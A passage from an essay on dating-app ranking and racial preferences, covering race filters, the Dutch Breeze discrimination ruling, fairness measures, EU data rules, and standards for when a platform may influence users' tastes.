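Some companies may hesitate to act because romantic choices seem too personal to influence. Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* quotes a study of sexual racism that calls this reluctance a "fundamental misapprehension", since desires don't exist independently of design and culture. That is a good answer to a company that claims to have no influence, but some designs are still more intrusive than others. A ranking meant to broaden a member's taste is more intrusive than a filter, because it carries out the company's instruction rather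 than the member's.

Inviting companies to decide which tastes need improving is also dangerous. In *Safe Sex in the Age of Big Tech Feminism*, Dvoskin and Kadri (2025) describe a similar danger in rules meant to keep women safe online. Bumble restricts unsolicited nude pictures, advertises against them on billboards and has worked with lawmakers to make sending them a crime. Dvoskin and Kadri accept that some safety measures help, but argue that broad bans also punish harmless activity and tend to benefit companies' finances and reputations. They would rather give people more power to shape the norms themselves. A dating company could likewise advertise a campaign against bias while steering members toward whoever keeps them subscribed, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because they can't see the ranking.

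Hutson and colleagues reply that design can change patterns of contact "without overriding users' decisional autonomy". This is true of most of their suggestions, because members can ignore a message or skip a profile, but less true of removing a filter that people rely on.

### What a race filter is worth to a minority

Suppose 1,000 men on a dating app meet all of a woman's requirements other than race. Of these men, 970 are white and 30 are Black, and the app shows her 25 a day in random order. A Black woman who wants a Black partner can see all 30 in two days if she has a race filter. Without one, she sees fewer than one a day on average and needs 40 days to get through all 1,000 profiles. A white woman who wants a white partner hardly needs the filter, because about 24 of the 25 men she sees each day are white.

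Removing the filter therefore hurts the minority user far more, although the usual aim is to help minorities. This fits what Hwang and colleagues found in sparsely populated states, where race filters were associated with same-race partners.

There is still a case for removing race filters. According to Ionescu and colleagues, filters may increase same-race pairing by making search results less diverse and by making race seem a legitimate basis for a decision. Removing them also gives the Black men in the example a chance with any white woman who would have filtered them out but might have liked one of them on sight.

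An app could let people search by language, religion or interests instead of race, which would help some minority users find one another. It could also offer the race filter only to minorities, but it would then have to record each member's race and give people different features based on it.

Removing the filter may also achieve little if the ranking stays the same. If the white woman skips the first few Black men she sees, a system that learns from her skips will show her fewer. It will also learn from the Black woman's likes and show her more of the men she wants, though more slowly than a filter would. This is why Hutson and colleagues treat the matching algorithm as a separate place to intervene.

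### The Breeze case

Hutson complained in 2018 that a bar with ten customers a day had to obey more civil rights rules than a platform with nine million daily visitors. His team thought regulation was unlikely any time soon. In 2023, a small Dutch dating app asked for a legal opinion on its own ranking.

Graduates of the Technical University of Delft founded the dating app Breeze in 2020. It has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day, so they can't get around the ranking by swiping further. The app has no chat. When two people like each other, Breeze charges them for the match and has them choose a time and place to meet. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the app has no race filter and doesn't ask about ethnicity. Its algorithm uses profile texts and records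 of whom people like, and has no access to photographs.

Some users told Breeze in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. Thomas Crul, a data analyst at the company, suspected that the algorithm was reinforcing human prejudices, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*. Most users were light-skinned, and Breeze believed that people often prefer their own ethnicity. Dark-skinned users would then get lower match scores, and the app showed people with high scores more often.

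Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory. Breeze asked whether the law allowed it to adapt the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match, since this might count as favoring them because of their skin color.

The Institute published its decision on September 6, 2023. It said that users are legally free to prefer certain ethnicities when they choose a date. But Dutch law forbids companies from discriminating in access to a service, and the Institute reasoned that an app that works much worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access. Because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, the discrimination was indirect, which means that a practice that looks neutral particularly affects one group.

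Indirect discrimination can be legal if a company shows that its aim is legitimate and its method is appropriate and necessary. Breeze offered no such justification, so the Institute said the company was both allowed and required to prevent the discriminatory effect.

The Institute added that a correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one. This matters because Dutch law strictly limits positive discrimination. The Institute had earlier rejected a plan by Eindhoven University of Technology to temporarily reserve all its academic posts for women. It approved the plan only after the university limited it to fields where fewer than 35% of academics were women.

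The decision's factual basis is weaker than its legal reasoning. The Institute accepted Breeze's account without statistics on how often the app showed each user's profile. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also think Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm. Finding people dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably does it better than random suggestions would. It is harder to say whether Breeze could have used another workable algorithm that did less harm to dark-skinned users. CoupLink's trial of a limit on exposure suggests that a platform can spread attention more widely without losing many matches, but it didn't measure effects by ethnicity.

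### Correcting for something the platform may not record

A company in Breeze's position has to decide what equal treatment would be. Suppose an average week on such an app looks like this:

| | Average light-skinned user | Average dark-skinned user |
|---|---|---|
| Times the app shows the profile | 10 | 6 |
| Days active | 5 | 3 |
| Share of viewers who like the profile | 20% | 12% |
| Likes received | 2.0 | 0.72 |

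De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss three measures of fairness that would produce different results here. Demographic parity requires equal average exposure, so the app fails. Conditional demographic parity compares people who are alike in some respect, such as how active they are. Both groups appear twice per active day, so the app passes. Equity requires exposure in proportion to merit, which in recommendation systems often means popularity. The app passes again, because 10 is to 6 as 20 is to 12.

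Neither pass is reassuring, because dark-skinned users may log in less as a result of getting so few matches, and treating popularity as merit implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. It also compounds the disadvantage of less popular groups. Light-skinned users get 2.8 times as many likes as dark-skinned users in the table, but would get 1.7 times as many with equal exposure.

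The Institute said that users may have their preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them, as this app would if it showed dark-skinned and light-skinned users equally often. To equalize likes, it would have to show dark-skinned users 1.7 times as often as light-skinned users, which is closer to the favoring Breeze had asked about.

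Breeze couldn't easily fill in such a table. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally bans processing data on ethnicity. It makes an exception for people who explicitly consent, but they may not be typical. If dark-skinned users with few matches are the least willing to state their ethnicity, the gap will look smaller than it is. The EU's AI Act allowed developers to use such data to correct bias only in "high-risk" systems, a category that doesn't include dating apps.

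The EU loosened that rule in 2026. A new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the article also covers systems that aren't high-risk if the bias is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A self-learning ranking like Breeze's probably qualifies. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that the reform weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. Platforms must also still collect the data from their users or guess it.

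Using ethnicity to measure bias is also different from using it to rank people. An algorithm discriminates directly if a variable, category or selection tool explicitly refers to a protected group, according to PrivacyWeb's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods. The law forbids this unless it makes a specific exception. A ranking bonus for dark skin would seem to meet that definition, even if it was meant to restore equality. A race filter might too, although Breeze didn't have one and the Institute didn't have to decide the question.

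Breeze could avoid some of these problems by reducing popularity bias for everyone, which requires no data on ethnicity. One proposal is to make recommendations mutual, so that if the app shows A to B, it also shows B to A. If every active user gets at least five recommendations, every active user is then also shown at least five times. This would remove only the part of the disadvantage that comes from unequal exposure. Breeze can also make changes outside the algorithm. It used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims, and now lets people choose the venue.

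There seems to have been no later ruling on a dating app's ranking. The closest came in February 2025, when the Institute decided that Facebook had indirectly discriminated against women by showing ads for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men. The Institute again interpreted "service" broadly, so the reasoning in the Breeze decision is more likely to apply to other dating apps.

### Preferences about being changed

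Discrimination law protects people whom a ranking leaves out, but it barely covers what a platform owes the person whose tastes it influences. To work this out, Ashton and Franklin propose looking at meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a meta-preference against liking it. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from learning or experience they sought out, and object to changes that someone else engineers without asking them.

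By this standard, influence is acceptable if the person endorses that way of being changed. Suppose Marcus and Paul both like only white women's profiles, but Marcus wishes he were open to women of other races and Paul is content as he is. A more varied ranking might help Marcus change in the way he wants, but it would push Paul toward a change he doesn't want. Marcus might still object to some methods, for example if he were glad to see more varied profiles but resented false match percentages like the ones OkCupid displayed.

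The two men's likes look the same, so the platform has to ask them. Ashton and Franklin suggest warning users in advance how a recommendation might affect them, as film ratings do for content, and showing people what the system has inferred about them and asking whether it is right. An app could tell Marcus that nearly all his likes go to white women and ask whether he wants to see more of the same. It could also tell him what a varied ranking would show him, but it couldn't honestly tell him how that ranking would affect his taste, because nobody has measured that.

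The standard also covers only the person whose taste might change. It gives the platform a reason not to try to reform Paul, but the women he never considers have interests too. The Institute's distinction helps here, since Paul may keep his preference and the platform may still refuse to amplify it.

### When the platform produced the endorsement

Leo, from an earlier example, used an app whose narrow ranking shifted his taste toward one kind of woman. Suppose the app also told him every week, without any evidence, that people who know their type find love sooner. After six months, he says he is glad the app helped him find his type. He endorses the change partly because the app taught him to value knowing his type. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their apparent approval. They say nobody knows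 how easy this would be.

A user's endorsement can still count even if a platform helped to produce it. Someone who approves of a varied ranking after trying and enjoying it is better informed than they were before. Leo's approval is suspect because it rests on a claim the app made up. If he learned that, and saw which profiles the app had passed over, he might change his mind.

Asking people before the influence begins would help. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If Leo had said when he joined that he didn't want his taste narrowed, the app should have treated that as a refusal. But many people have no opinion about a ranking until they have used one, and serious experiences such as illness can change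 meta-preferences without any manipulation.

A platform could therefore ask again after a few months of a different ranking. It could also describe the narrow ranking to similar members who never had it. If 70% of those who had it approved and only 20% of the others did, exposure would explain most of the approval. The platform would still have to find out whether the exposure had informed people or persuaded them. It couldn't find this out by asking them how they had changed, since Driebe and colleagues found that people are poor judges of that.

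### Two simpler standards

A platform could instead respect the preferences each person arrived with. This rule would protect Leo from the narrow ranking, as scoring him by his original taste would, but it would also hold Marcus to a taste he wants to lose. Ashton and Franklin consider it a harm to deny people a change they want, because it can trap them in a state they dislike. Outside influences have also shaped the preferences people arrive with, especially if they have used other apps.

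Disclosure is a less demanding standard, under which a platform may influence people as long as it tells them how. Apryl Williams, who wrote a book on racism in online dating, favors transparency in Harvard Gazette (2024) and encourages users to request the data companies hold on them. Hers included her location, every picture she had uploaded and every conversation with a match. Disclosure is probably the easiest of these standards to enforce, because a regulator can compare what a company says about its ranking with how the ranking works.

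But knowing about an influence doesn't give people a way to refuse it, especially if everyone nearby uses the same app. The notice can also influence people, as OkCupid's match percentages did. A label saying the app chose someone to broaden your tastes might make you curious or put you off.

The standards give different results for the openly announced varied ranking. Respecting the preferences people arrived with would rule it out for both Marcus and Paul if it was likely to change their tastes, while the disclosure standard would allow it for both. The meta-preference standard would allow it only for Marcus, which seems right if we consider only the two men's interests. A platform could apply this standard by making the varied ranking a setting that is off by default and plainly described, since people can't endorse a method they don't know about. Paul would never turn it on, so to help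 the women his ranking leaves out, the platform would need measures that don't depend on his consent, such as more equal exposure.
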